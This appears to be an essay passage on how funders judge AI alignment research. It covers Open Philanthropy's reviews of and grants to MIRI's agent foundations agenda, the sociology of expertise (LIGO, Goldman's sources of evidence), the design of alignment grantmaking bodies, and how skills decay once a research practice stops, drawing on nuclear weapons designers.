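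If MIRI was right that reviewers would react in much the same way to real and illusory progress, their reaction was weak evidence. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a paper is real progress and that it isn't. Soares, who believed in the work, gave "Inductive Coherence" a 20% chance of a good review. Suppose the chance would be 5% if the paper were worthless. After a middling or bad review, the probability of real progress is

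0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 46%,

hardly lower than before. But after a good review it is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%. On these numbers a funder should ignore most unimpressed reviewers and take an impressed one seriously.

Beckstead had invited Soares to propose a better test, but Soares's published reply doesn't contain one. Soares does say he would have been greatly surprised if an adviser felt that they understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood the paper, and still thought that it had no bearing on the problem. This is close to an ideological Turing test, and it would have been a fair standard for strong evidence against MIRI.

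The advisers did not meet this standard in 2016. One who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" thought it very possible that they had misjudged the result. Another could only speculate about why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, and Soares replied that the speculation missed the main reason. Soares later recalled that even Dewey's summary, written halfway through the process, revealed many misunderstandings, including of ideas Soares thought he had already explained. He blamed himself for not checking sooner. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and done alignment research himself, so even a well-prepared person can lack fluency after 100 hours of study and conversation.

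One critic argued more harshly that if MIRI could not explain the value of its work to someone as sympathetic as Dewey, its research probably wasn't very good, and it looked more like a mystical tradition than a research group. That seems too strong, because the reasons for choosing one mathematical problem over another can be hard to put into words in any field. But a funder can't give much credit for reasons that nobody has managed to explain.

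Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had a different objection to the review. In comments that Soares published with his own, he argued that progress at this stage meant stating problems clearly. He expected the solutions that eventually mattered to have very simple cores, and said a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think "I could have thought of that." He regarded difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. By this standard, rewarding technical difficulty at all was a mistake. But worthless ideas can look simple too, so the standard also needs a way to distinguish them from valuable ones, such as whether an idea helps anybody solve the next problem.

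### Dewey's 10 percent

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own reasoning. He summarised MIRI's case in four steps: advanced AI will have an enormous effect, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough; designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes; even small mistakes could be catastrophic; and so the right response is to understand reasoning thoroughly first. Soares called the central steps a decent summary, but preferred to speak of small early design decisions that make a system very hard to align later.

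Dewey agreed with much of this but doubted that agent foundations would provide the understanding. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that its formal descriptions would apply to early advanced AI systems. He knew of no case where a complete description of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The agenda also had few strong supporters among AI researchers, including those who took alignment seriously. Taking both points together, he gave about a 20% chance that the agenda would significantly help people build aligned systems if it matured and little other alignment research took place.

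He then estimated a roughly 75% chance that other research was more promising, especially an approach Christiano had been developing, in which AI systems learn to reason from human examples and feedback. If that approach worked, agent foundations would have little to add. This brought his estimate down to about 10%, which he considered the right figure for the funding decision.

Dewey put the chance that the research would help significantly at 10%. He did not put it as low as 1% because MIRI's staff were thoughtful, had a good record on AI risk and disagreed with him. A 10% chance was enough for him to want some of the research to continue, since hardly anyone else would pay for it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to gather more evidence, and he was ambivalent about helping it grow.

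Several replies challenged the comparison with Christiano's approach. Dai worried that it looked more promising only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough for people to criticise the code, and that many of their problems would eventually arise for MIRI as well. Dewey accepted that Dai's point had some merit but still found the case for Christiano's work easier to understand. Ease of understanding is a reasonable consideration for a funder, although an idea can also be easy to understand because nobody has yet worked on the difficult part.

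Another commenter objected that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, and that the funder had not consulted similarly sceptical advisers when it made a much larger grant to OpenAI. Somebody else replied that no one outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano. Both points can be true, since a panel can include the best-informed outsider and still lean towards one side of the main disagreement in the field.

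A third objection was that Dewey expected too much from formal theory. Engineers use temporal logic to reason about programs that run at the same time and share data. The logic describes only part of such a program, but it helps engineers avoid mistakes in that part. A theory of reasoning might be useful in the same limited way. Dewey found the comparison interesting.

Dewey also pointed out a weakness in his argument from the lack of supporters. MIRI's work on decision theory had few supporters among philosophers too, but he considered it a significant step forward because a handful of philosophers who had examined it closely thought so. He thought the same could in principle be true of agent foundations, but he had no similar endorsement from AI researchers, and he wasn't sure how many strong supporters it would take to change his mind.

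### One enthusiastic review

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The first reason it cited was a machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy does not name the reviewer, but it says the reviewer was interested in AI safety, was rated outstanding by at least one of its close advisers, and had a similar reputation in machine learning generally. It had previously found nobody with similar qualifications and similar enthusiasm for MIRI's research.

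The other main reason, unrelated to research quality, was that Open Philanthropy had made more grants in AI safety by 2017, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it had become more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

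The earlier calculation shows why it could be reasonable that one review outweighed so many others. Enthusiasm was rare and hard to explain if the work was worthless. The review also concerned a stronger result than the papers that outsiders had read in 2016. Still, a favourable opinion counts for less when it is the most favourable of many. If eight people had each reviewed the work, with a 5% chance of liking it if it was worthless and a 20% chance if it was real progress, the chance that at least one of them liked it would be 34% for worthless work and 83% for real progress. Learning only that someone out of eight was enthusiastic would therefore raise a 50% belief in progress to about 71%, instead of the 80% that would follow if there had been only one reviewer.

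The change surprised some observers. The critic who had compared MIRI to a mystical tradition had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would not be more favourable. The critic lost, and the money went to MIRI.

### Later grants

Open Philanthropy's support continued to grow, while its published reasons became shorter:

| Date | Amount | Period | Main published basis for the amount |
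|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Technical review, with strong reservations |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | Positive review of logical induction, and less worry about endorsement |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million, including a later addition | 2 years | Judgement of a committee |
| February 2020 | $7.70 million | 2 years | Judgement of a committee |

The 2019 grant supplemented the three-year grant from 2017. For both later grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that the combined judgements of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support had determined the amount. It published no new technical review with either grant.

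The 2020 award was the largest grant MIRI had received. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records its share as $6.24 million, and the remaining $1.46 million came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI (2020) expected this award and the rest of the 2019 money to cover about 60% of its budget for two years. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* (2020) records another $50,000 that passed through MIRI that November for AI Impacts, a project on strategic questions.

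These larger sums are poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had come to believe in agent foundations. They were for general support, and by 2019 MIRI had put much of its effort into more engineering-heavy research, which it mostly kept private. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The review of logical induction provided part of that case, but outsiders had no comparable way to judge the private work.

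### Who knew what

The people who took part had very different relations to the agenda:

| Participant | Standing in agent foundations | Contributory expertise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's researchers | Contributory | Some mathematics and logic, but newcomers to online learning |
| Christiano | Contributory in at least one part, through joint papers | Theoretical computer science and another alignment agenda |
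| Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei | Informed readers, with some gaps in fluency | Machine learning and its safety |
| The academic reviewers | Mostly readers of one paper | Neighbouring parts of computer science |
| Dewey | Partly fluent in 2016, more so by 2017 | Earlier alignment research, grantmaking |
| Beckstead and Karnofsky | Partly fluent after years of discussion | Grantmaking and setting priorities |

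No one on the funder's side was simply a special interactional expert of the kind Collins became among the physicists, though Dewey came closest. By 2017 he could state MIRI's basic case well enough for Soares to accept most of his summary, yet he still rejected MIRI's conclusion. This was close to the outcome Soares had said would surprise him. But Dewey found the more detailed arguments neither clear nor persuasive, so he had shown fluency in the general case for the agenda but not in all of its mathematics.

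### Good judges, wrong standards or different forecasts

One explanation of the outcome is that contributors to neighbouring fields judged the work well, and on technical points they largely did. They found gaps in a proof, recognised the paper that took rare skill, and correctly said that two others were modest. Soares himself described neither as particularly compelling on its own. Nothing in the record suggests that a fluent outsider without their training could have made these technical judgements.

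Another partial explanation is that the reviewers did not know the standards behind the agenda. They looked for efficient algorithms, natural examples and links to the existing literature, while MIRI was looking for basic gaps in the theory of reasoning. This helps explain why they saw little value in two modest papers whose conflict led to logical induction. Soares also wrote that MIRI had not talked much with Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei about the reasoning behind its agenda. However, the reviewer who worked on decisions with limited computing power did examine the definitions and had specific reasons for thinking them unsuitable. Dewey had many conversations with MIRI's staff about the agenda's purpose and still had doubts. Christiano, who knew the agenda's standards from his own work, had chosen a different approach.

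The third possibility is that the two sides disagreed mainly about strategy. Soares thought that two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers'. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. Someone could understand every line of "Inductive Coherence" without learning who was right on either point, because neither depends on whether a theorem is true or difficult to prove.

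This seems the best explanation of why the first grant was so small. If the advisers had shared Soares's forecasts, they would have seen few alternatives, so even modest progress would have been worth a lot of money. If they had admired the papers but kept their own forecasts, they would still have expected little effect on safety, as happened with the proof-checking paper. Technical skill is relevant to those forecasts, since people who build machine learning systems know more about where the technology may go, but it can't settle them. The advisers' skill therefore gave them less authority on the agenda's importance than on its proofs.

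### What hindsight can show

The advisers had thought agent foundations would be least useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that looks by far the most likely course. Developers train their models with human feedback, a method related to the approach Dewey preferred. No leading company is known to rely on logical induction to keep its models safe. MIRI hoped basic research would steer the field towards AI systems that people understand in principle, but so far it has not. MIRI eventually stopped leading the agenda, although some of its researchers continued the work elsewhere.

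This supports the advisers' doubts about whether the agenda would apply to real systems. It is much weaker evidence about MIRI's warning that systems built without a principled understanding would be very hard to align. Nobody has yet shown how to align AI far more capable than people, so the warning could still prove correct. Even if it does, agent foundations might not have helped.

Later events also don't show what a larger grant in 2016 would have achieved. Open Philanthropy withheld $1 million for about a year, then raised its support to an average of $1.25 million a year. That difference is too small to reveal much about the agenda's potential.

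Dewey's estimate is hard to check for a similar reason. Suppose agent foundations never helps anyone align an AI system. Dewey, who put the chance of success at 10%, would have expected this, but so would an enthusiast who had put it at 30%. One failure would be only weak evidence for Dewey's estimate over the enthusiast's, even though a funder who believed the enthusiast would have had good reason to give MIRI much more.

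## Relying on other people's expertise

Open Philanthropy could ask qualified people to check MIRI's proofs instead of checking them itself. But its staff still had to choose those people and decide how far to trust Christiano when he was more optimistic than the other advisers. Every funder who takes advice has to make similar choices, often without being able to follow the research.

### Expertise about experts

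Collins and Evans call the ability to judge experts meta-expertise. Some of it takes no technical knowledge. People who lived near the Sellafield nuclear plant in north-west England distrusted its official reassurances because they knew the plant had not been fully open with them before. Collins and colleagues describe this as turning a social judgement about whom to trust into a technical judgement about what is true. A funder does the same when they read a company's safety results more sceptically after learning that it once withheld a bad result.

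A little technical knowledge is enough to spot someone who has even less. One protester argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers to develop them, and anybody with some school science could see the mistake. This skill, called downward discrimination, lets a grantmaker reject the worst applications, but it doesn't help in choosing between two researchers who both know far more than the grantmaker does.

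Researchers make that sort of choice partly from what they know about one another. When gravitational-wave physicists decided whether to believe a colleague's result, they considered whether they had worked with the person, how often the person had failed before, who else was in the same network, and even the person's nationality. They used these criteria, some of which look like plain prejudice, to settle disputes that the experiments had left open. Funders who have spent years among alignment researchers pick up similar information. Other funders may have to rely on job titles and citation counts, and Collins and colleagues point out that citation counts are a poor guide to new work.

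### What LIGO's managers brought with them

Referred expertise is the use of experience from one field to judge another. Collins and Evans named it after referred pain, such as leg pain caused by a back injury. Collins and colleagues later divided it into two kinds. A physicist who applies knowledge of particle detectors to a technical question about gravitational waves is using technical referred expertise, which works only if the physicist has also become fluent in the new field. A manager who draws on experience of how scientists behave is using referred discrimination, which does not require that fluency. Such a manager knows that scientists who champion an approach often insist that rival ideas will never work and that their own is simple and ready to use, and can tell when to discount these claims.

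Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, applied the idea to directors of large scientific projects. These directors must make technical decisions about sciences they have never contributed to, and the scientists who have contributed must respect those decisions. Collins and Sanders interviewed two directors and concluded that directors manage this by combining fluency in the new science with referred expertise from an old one.

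Gary Sanders knew this problem from experience. He and Barry Barish, both particle physicists, had been building a detector for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American accelerator, until Congress cancelled the collider in 1993. The next year Barish took over LIGO, which was close to collapse, and recruited Sanders as project manager. According to an account in CERN Courier, LIGO already had plenty of people who understood physics and interferometers but needed stronger engineering and project management.

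As Sanders recalled in the oral history *Gary H. Sanders* (1998), he and Barish soon decided that LIGO would be easier to build than their accelerator detector. It came closer to some physical limits, but its management, budget, schedule and most of its technology were simpler. Barish would not commit until he had examined the cost estimate, schedule and design and had the freedom to change them. The engineers wanted someone who would make a decision when they brought finished work for approval, which they felt the previous director could not do. Sanders also judged that Ronald Drever, who had probably contributed more of LIGO's techniques than anyone else, was unsuited to a large project because he could never stop improving a design and let people build it.

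Barish and Sanders could make all these judgements without having built an interferometer. But they had built other complicated instruments, and they knew what a realistic schedule looked like and how projects fail. A grantmaker who has only talked to researchers doesn't have this experience.

One LIGO scientist was disappointed that the project manager, two years into the job, had no real grasp of what it takes to detect gravitational waves with an interferometer. About twenty of the original thirty or forty members left, including Bob Spero, whose doubts about noise Collins later put to Barish. Sanders admitted that he and Barish never quite understood how to run the project successfully while making these people feel useful. LIGO was large enough to replace them, but an alignment agenda with five researchers might not survive a similar change of management.

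Sanders's forecasts were also better on some subjects than on others. In October 1998 he expected all three of LIGO's detectors to reach their planned sensitivity by the end of 2001, though he warned that the sources of noise were hard to predict. Construction went much as he had said, and the detectors began searching in 2002, but they didn't reach the planned sensitivity until 2005. His experience seems to have been a better guide to building the instrument than to predicting how it would perform.

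Experience also hadn't made either man reliable at spotting important research, even in particle physics. As a young physicist, Sanders turned down a place on an experiment because he thought it was "just the same old thing", and Barish left another because it bored him. Both experiments led to Nobel Prizes. Sanders attributed his miss partly to luck and wasn't convinced he had judged badly.

The reviewer in Physics World complained that Collins and Evans had left referred expertise undeveloped in their book, although their claim that scientists have little authority outside their own narrow fields depended on it. That claim can be true only if the general lessons of doing science are of little use in other fields. LIGO suggests that they are quite useful, at least for judging whether a plan is realistic. An interpretability researcher assessing a proposal about debate can probably tell whether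 the team has allowed enough time and computing power, but might do no better than a well-informed outsider at predicting whether debate will matter.

### The programme officer who had done the theory

LIGO also needed a supporter inside the government. Richard Isaacson earned his doctorate in 1967 and, according to UMD Physics' *New APS Award Honors Richard Isaacson*, researched how gravitational waves arise and travel. In the early 1970s he joined the National Science Foundation (NSF), where he reviewed funding proposals, including one from Rainer Weiss, an MIT physicist who wanted to detect the waves with lasers.

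There were good reasons to reject the proposal. The lasers would have to measure changes about a thousandth the width of an atomic nucleus, which most people thought impossible, and nobody knew what might produce waves strong enough to detect. In MPR News' *Billion-dollar gamble* (2019), Weiss says such a proposal would normally have been "dead on arrival".

Isaacson's thesis had shown in detail that gravitational waves behave like other waves, such as light and radar, and that someone might conceivably measure them. Einstein had gone back and forth on whether they existed, but Isaacson had done the calculation, so he could be confident that there was something to look for. He could not know from the thesis whether the lasers would work or how strong the waves would be. He left those questions to years of prototype tests, feasibility studies and expert panels, and kept the project alive inside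 the NSF in the meantime. He relied on his own judgement about the part of the science he had practised and paid other people to investigate the rest, which seems a good model for a specialist who makes grants.

Isaacson also understood the institution, and Weiss gives his knowledge of "how the system worked" as much weight as his knowledge of the science. In his 2007 talk, *Development of LIGO*, Isaacson said that construction required a hundredfold increase in the small field's annual research budget, and he described LIGO as a gamble that had yet to pay off. LIGO made its first detection in 2015, thirteen years after he retired.

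Weiss calls Isaacson a hero, but Weiss was the applicant, and we know the story because the gamble succeeded. By Weiss's own account, Isaacson became the main advocate for the programme he was running and did most of its strategy. Had LIGO found nothing, he would look like an official who had grown too attached to a project to stop it. Astronomers feared at the time that LIGO would take money from telescopes that were sure to produce results. Isaacson had to persuade a long series of panels and superiors over almost three decades, which protected the NSF. An alignment grantmaker with similar convictions may have to persuade only one colleague in a fortnight.

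### Choosing the first adviser

A funder who can't judge research can hire an adviser who can, but to pick a good one, the funder must already be able to tell good advisers from bad ones. Asking a third person to recommend an adviser doesn't solve this problem, because the funder must then know whether that person's recommendations are good.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in his 2020 essay "What Money Cannot Buy" that if people without expertise can't distinguish real experts from the many who wrongly claim to be experts, then money can't buy expertise, and the buyers have to understand the subject themselves. He repeated the argument that November in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (Wentworth, 2020). His example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, by Wentworth's account, a dairy farmer protected his family by infecting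 them with cowpox. The king could have paid any price for this knowledge, but he had no way of telling the farmer from the faith healers.

The example is less hopeless than it looks, because nobody needed to understand medicine to compare death rates. Doctors in England had been inoculating people with smallpox itself for fifty years, and in the 1720s the physician James Jurin counted the deaths. Roughly one in fifty people died after inoculation, compared with about one in seven who caught the disease naturally. The king's grandson and successor, Louis XVI, had himself inoculated within weeks of the funeral.

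So the chain of advisers can end at anything the funder can check for themselves. Money can then buy expertise quite well, for instance through a prize for a result that anyone can recognise. Alignment has a few such results. For example, a funder could pay someone to plant a hidden flaw in a model and see which team finds it. But funders most want to know whether a method will control a system far more capable than people, and Wentworth's argument is strongest there because nobody can yet check this.

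Collins and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they asked who should choose the experts for a public decision. Politicians and the public had been wrong about the MMR vaccine and about Laetrile, a supposed cancer drug. Scientists had been wrong to ignore the Cumbrian sheep farmers. Collins and colleagues proposed a panel of practitioners and social scientists who understand how science works. They call its members the Owls because an owl can look in opposite directions. Somebody still has to appoint the Owls, but part of their job, reporting how far the experts agree, is easier than judging the science. In alignment they would often have to report disagreement, which would at least stop a funder from mistaking one adviser's opinion for the view of the field.

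### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful about lay people. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), he listed five kinds of evidence they can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the appraisals of people qualified to assess them (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

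**Arguments** are easy to find in alignment, because researchers criticise one another in public and at length. Goldman thought that people who can't judge an expert's premises may still notice which experts answer objections and which don't. But they may also reward quickness and good prose. A written exchange over several weeks is probably better evidence than a live debate, since it gives slower thinkers time to reply.

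**Agreement** counts for much less when experts have copied one another. Suppose that each adviser is right 70% of the time about whether a method works, and that the funder starts out undecided. One favourable opinion raises the probability that it works to 70%. Three favourable opinions, if the advisers reached them independently, raise it to

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%.

If two of the advisers repeat what the third told them, the probability stays at 70%. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so counting the followers adds no evidence. Many alignment researchers trained in the same few programmes, work in the same few offices and read the same forum, so their opinions are partly linked, though less than those of the guru's followers. If three of them agree, that is stronger evidence than one opinion but weaker than agreement among three people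 without those ties. A funder can find out how much the extra opinions add by asking each adviser how they reached their opinion and whom they had talked to.

A funder can learn little from credentials in alignment. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can run experiments, but not that they can judge whether agent foundations is promising. Eminent people may also be out of touch. Collins and Evans give the example of the virologist Peter Duesberg and the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis, who had excellent credentials but out-of-date expertise. They contributed to President Thabo Mbeki's decision not to distribute antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women in South Africa, which he defended by pointing to scientific disputes he had found on the internet. A sociologist who knew the HIV researchers of the late 1990s could have told him, even without a medical degree, that they had already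 settled the question.

Nearly every competent adviser in alignment has a conflict of interest. Those at AI companies may own shares, those at universities may be applying to the same fund, and those at nonprofits have agendas that compete with the applicant's. A funder who excluded them all would have almost nobody to ask, so it makes more sense to consider how each adviser's interests might bias their advice. For example, a researcher's praise for a rival for the same money deserves more attention than praise for a former student.

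**Track records** are the best evidence where they exist. In Goldman's example, someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. An alignment adviser may have results that other groups have replicated, or may have correctly predicted what the next models would do. These are worth asking about, but they cover a few years at most and concern models that people can still supervise. Relying on track records also shuts out newcomers. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reader's notes on *Rethinking Expertise*, lists this as a weakness, along with their uselessness in new fields. Collins and Evans preferred experience as a criterion, though they said it didn't guarantee competence.

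Together, these sources can help a funder avoid bad advisers on experimental work, where results come quickly and other groups can repeat them. They help much less with a theoretical agenda that has a handful of researchers, because those researchers are the ones who understand it best.

### Whose judgement decides

Funders have organised their advice in several ways, each with its own typical conflict of interest:

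| Arrangement | Who decides | Typical conflict of interest | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical advisers | The funder's staff, after hearing the advice | Advisers prefer their own approach | Coefficient also has technical grantmakers on its staff |
| Regranting | One researcher with a budget | Friends and colleagues apply | Manifund has had 22 regrantors in all |
| Temporary recommenders | Several part-time assessors, then the donor | Assessors belong to the community they assess | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 12 recommenders and $64 million |
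| Researchers as programme directors | The director, within an agency's rules | The director's own agenda has an advantage | Britain's Alignment Project, more than £27 million |
| Grantmakers from other fields | The grantmaker, relying on briefings | Few personal ties, but dependence on whoever does the briefing | Coefficient's generalist posts favour people who already know the field |

The first solution was to consult technical advisers. When Open Philanthropy helped fund the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition for AI safety research, it took advice from Dario Amodei, then a machine learning researcher, and it consulted him again for the MIRI review. Staff who take advice this way still make the final decision, so they can overrule an adviser on strategy while accepting the same person's opinion of a proof. But an adviser's interests can change. Amodei now runs Anthropic, so any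 funder would find it hard to treat his opinion of research on Anthropic's models as disinterested.

Regranting removes the step in which a researcher has to convince a grantmaker, but it is still small. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants worth about $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026, an average of roughly $14,000. Some are the small technical grants one would expect a specialist to make. For example, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, gave $13,000 to TransformerLens, a software tool for that research. But his largest grant by far was $200,000 to Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Five regrantors gave Forethought a total of $365,000, about 18% of the money granted.

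Regrantors also need advisers when a grant falls outside their own specialties, and they say so openly. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and described his view of it as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Thomas Larsen asked several people he trusted about a project on how AI systems might cooperate without communicating, and backed it after they all recommended it. Regrantors also disclose their ties to grantees. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, she mentioned that her organisation was working with it. Disclosure lets other people give a decision less weight, but usually only after the regrantor has made it.

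The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads the decision over several temporary recommenders. Each estimates how valuable the first dollars to an organisation would be and how quickly that value would fall with further funding. Software combines these estimates into a proposed allocation, and the donors, chiefly the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, make the final choice. The system deliberately favours organisations that one recommender loves over those that everybody quite likes. This helps unusual agendas with a single well-informed supporter, but it can also help an applicant with one loyal friend on the panel, so the system depends a good deal on recommenders declaring such ties and on the others challenging them.

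Experienced grantmakers from other fields have fewer friends among the applicants. They also bring referred discrimination, which can be very useful in the right job. For eight months in 1994 Sanders led 25 people at Los Alamos in an investigation of wartime radiation experiments on human subjects, though he said he knew nothing about biology. Such an investigation, like setting up a new research institute, needs somebody who can organise experts and ask for evidence. But a newcomer choosing between two theories of how an AI system should reason has to rely on other people for nearly all of the technical judgement, and will be slow to notice if those people all come from one side.

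Research agencies often hire a scientist for a few years and let them choose which projects to fund. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied this at ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, in "Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds" (2018). Outside reviewers score the proposals, but programme directors need not follow the scores. Goldstein and Kearney found that directors tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially those that at least one reviewer rated highly. A committee that ranked proposals by average score would have passed over some of these.

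The directors' preference makes sense for an agency that can tolerate many failures in return for a few large successes. It resembles Open Philanthropy's decision to let one enthusiastic review of logical induction outweigh many lukewarm ones. But a bad proposal can also divide reviewers, so the preference isn't in itself a sign of good judgement. The director has to work out which reviewer is right, and someone who has done related research can do that better than a generalist.

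Britain has used this model for alignment. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body similar to ARPA-E, hired the researcher David Dalrymple to direct a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme aims to produce mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do, an approach Dalrymple had been developing before he joined. He could judge the technical proposals himself, but the officials who hired him had in effect already made the most important decision, that this approach deserved £59 million.

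At the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, staff researchers helped define the problems applicants could work on, and outside experts advised on which projects to choose. AI companies contribute to the fund, although some of the research may reflect badly on their products. The staff's own interests are harder to separate from their expertise. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented the debate agenda, was the institute's chief scientist when the project began. He now leads Resolution, with money from Coefficient Giving. The people best able to direct a programme are often the ones other funders most want doing research, so an agency that hires them should expect some to leave.

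## Keeping an agenda alive without practising it

A funder that stops paying for an agenda can still have the papers, and staff who can discuss them, without having anyone who can do the research. It may then be unable to restart the agenda later, even if it expected to.

Suppose the last team working on debate broke up tomorrow. Its papers, code and experimental logs would cost almost nothing to store and could last for decades. A strategist who had spent two years talking with the team could explain why its members expected debate to favour true claims and which objections had worried them most. But neither the files nor the strategist would replace a researcher who has trained models to debate and can tell from a few odd transcripts that one model is winning because its arguments are long.

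Skills are easier to lose than papers. MacKenzie (1996) makes this point about nuclear weapons designers in *Knowing Machines*, in a study he first published with Graham Spinardi in 1995. Once a document is widely copied, only a catastrophe could destroy its contents, but skills decay without practice and may die out if the people who have them don't teach anyone.

### Fluency after the researchers leave

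Fluency may depend on practice too, but on other people's practice. Collins and Evans call interactional expertise parasitic when someone has it on its own, because they think it decays without regular contact with people who do the work. The tennis coach who never played keeps up by listening to players. If every player retired, the coach could still talk about serves, but nobody would bring new observations from the court or correct the coach's mistakes.

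If Collins and Evans are right, a strategist's fluency in an agenda starts to decline when its researchers leave. One reason is that explanations get simplified over time. For example, MIRI's logical induction treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a betting market. Its guarantees describe how prices behave in the long run, and give little assurance about the price of a particular statement on a particular day. After years of explaining the idea to donors, a strategist could easily start describing it as a way to get reliable probabilities, with no theorist there to correct the mistake.

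The rest of the field also advances. A strategist may correctly remember that the debate team's models were too weak to argue about physics, but not realise that newer models are strong enough.

Nobody has measured how fast this happens, and Collins and Evans say the idea "needs testing philosophically and practically". The closest evidence is Collins's second test, which he took after some years of less contact with gravitational-wave physicists. They scored him almost as highly as their own colleagues, so expertise gained from a decade of immersion may fade slowly. But Collins had not lost touch completely, and the physicists were still at work, so he could catch up by asking them. A fairer test would use a field that everyone had abandoned, with retired practitioners as judges, though their own command of the language might have weakened by then.

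Goddiksen disputed the claim that practice languages are parasitic. This fits with Goddiksen's view that people can learn a basic form of a field's language from its literature, since reading a good written record could then do some of the refreshing. Collins and Evans were not convinced, because in their view people who learn a science in a classroom become fluent in the version teachers present, which differs from how researchers talk about unfinished work. For a strategist, the disagreement is about degree. Rereading the debate team's papers would probably correct a misremembered result, but it would not reveal which results the team had privately stopped believing.

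### What weapons designers knew

The American nuclear weapons laboratories tried to preserve a practice after its central activity, explosive testing, ended in September 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff, chiefly from Los Alamos and Livermore and mostly between 1989 and 1991, about how designers worked and what they needed to know.

Designers predicted a weapon's performance with simulation programs called codes, typically between 100,000 and a million lines long. The underlying physics was well established, but the codes only approximated it. One interviewee said the codes explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50%. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the energy of the explosion came within 25% of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer for reasons nobody understood.

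Designers filled the gap with what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to trust, which approximations were safe, and how a weapon would respond to temperature, age or small variations in manufacture. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers received 150 to 200 factory reports a month for each weapon system about parts with a nick or a scratch, and had to decide whether the damage mattered.

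One designer had tried to put all this into a classified textbook and failed because, he said, the knowledge was "too dynamic". New designers learned by working alongside senior ones. The interviewees estimated that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and that the country had only about fifty to seventy good designers.

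The interviewees had reasons to exaggerate. Some of the testimony came from a campaign against a ban on testing, and members of an elite profession are likely to call themselves irreplaceable when it is under threat. MacKenzie acknowledges both problems. He adds that the designers had specialised in compact, highly refined weapons, which left little margin for error, and that simpler designs would have needed less judgement. The failed textbook is harder to discount, because its author was trying to share his knowledge with everyone who had the right clearance.

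### Trusting the codes too far

The designers mainly feared that their successors would be overconfident, and some had seen this happen before. The United States had also stopped testing for three years from 1958. Older interviewees remembered that laboratory staff came to depend on and trust their codes more during that time, especially as senior colleagues left. One said that people began "to lose touch with reality".

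The confidence collapsed soon after testing resumed. Some weapons contained tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays within years, and an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how this decay would affect performance. The result cast doubt on many weapons already in service. During the three years without testing, the laboratories had no explosions that could expose errors in their codes, though the codes had become no worse.

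In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 of its leading current and retired members to discuss the laboratory's future. One of them predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", particularly people who had designed the weapons themselves or wanted to please someone in Washington. MacKenzie expected the danger to be greater than in 1958, because newer simulations were far more refined and produced persuasive pictures.

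A dormant alignment agenda may leave behind tools as well as papers. Suppose an AI company keeps using a lie detector for several years after the team that built it has left. Coding agents could maintain the software and adapt it to each new model, so the company would still get scores. But the people reading them might never have seen the detector fail. A strategist who knew the detector only from conversation could repeat the team's list of known weaknesses but would have trouble recognising a new one.

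### The laboratories after testing

The anthropologist Laura McNamara spent six years at Los Alamos, starting in 1997, and studied how the end of nuclear testing affected the people who worked there. McNamara (2002) explains in *Representing Time* that the tests had trained people as well as checked the weapons. A test could take from six months to five years to prepare, and novices learned the work by helping. A successful explosion then proved to everyone that the designers were competent.

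From 1995 the laboratories relied on simulations, smaller experiments and old test data instead, and each year experts met to certify that the weapons would work. A senior designer whom McNamara calls Robert dismissed the certification as a paper exercise. He wanted to know who would certify the experts and, later, their replacements. Any funder who consults a second generation of advisers on a dormant agenda will have the same problem, because the people who could have vouched for those advisers will be gone.

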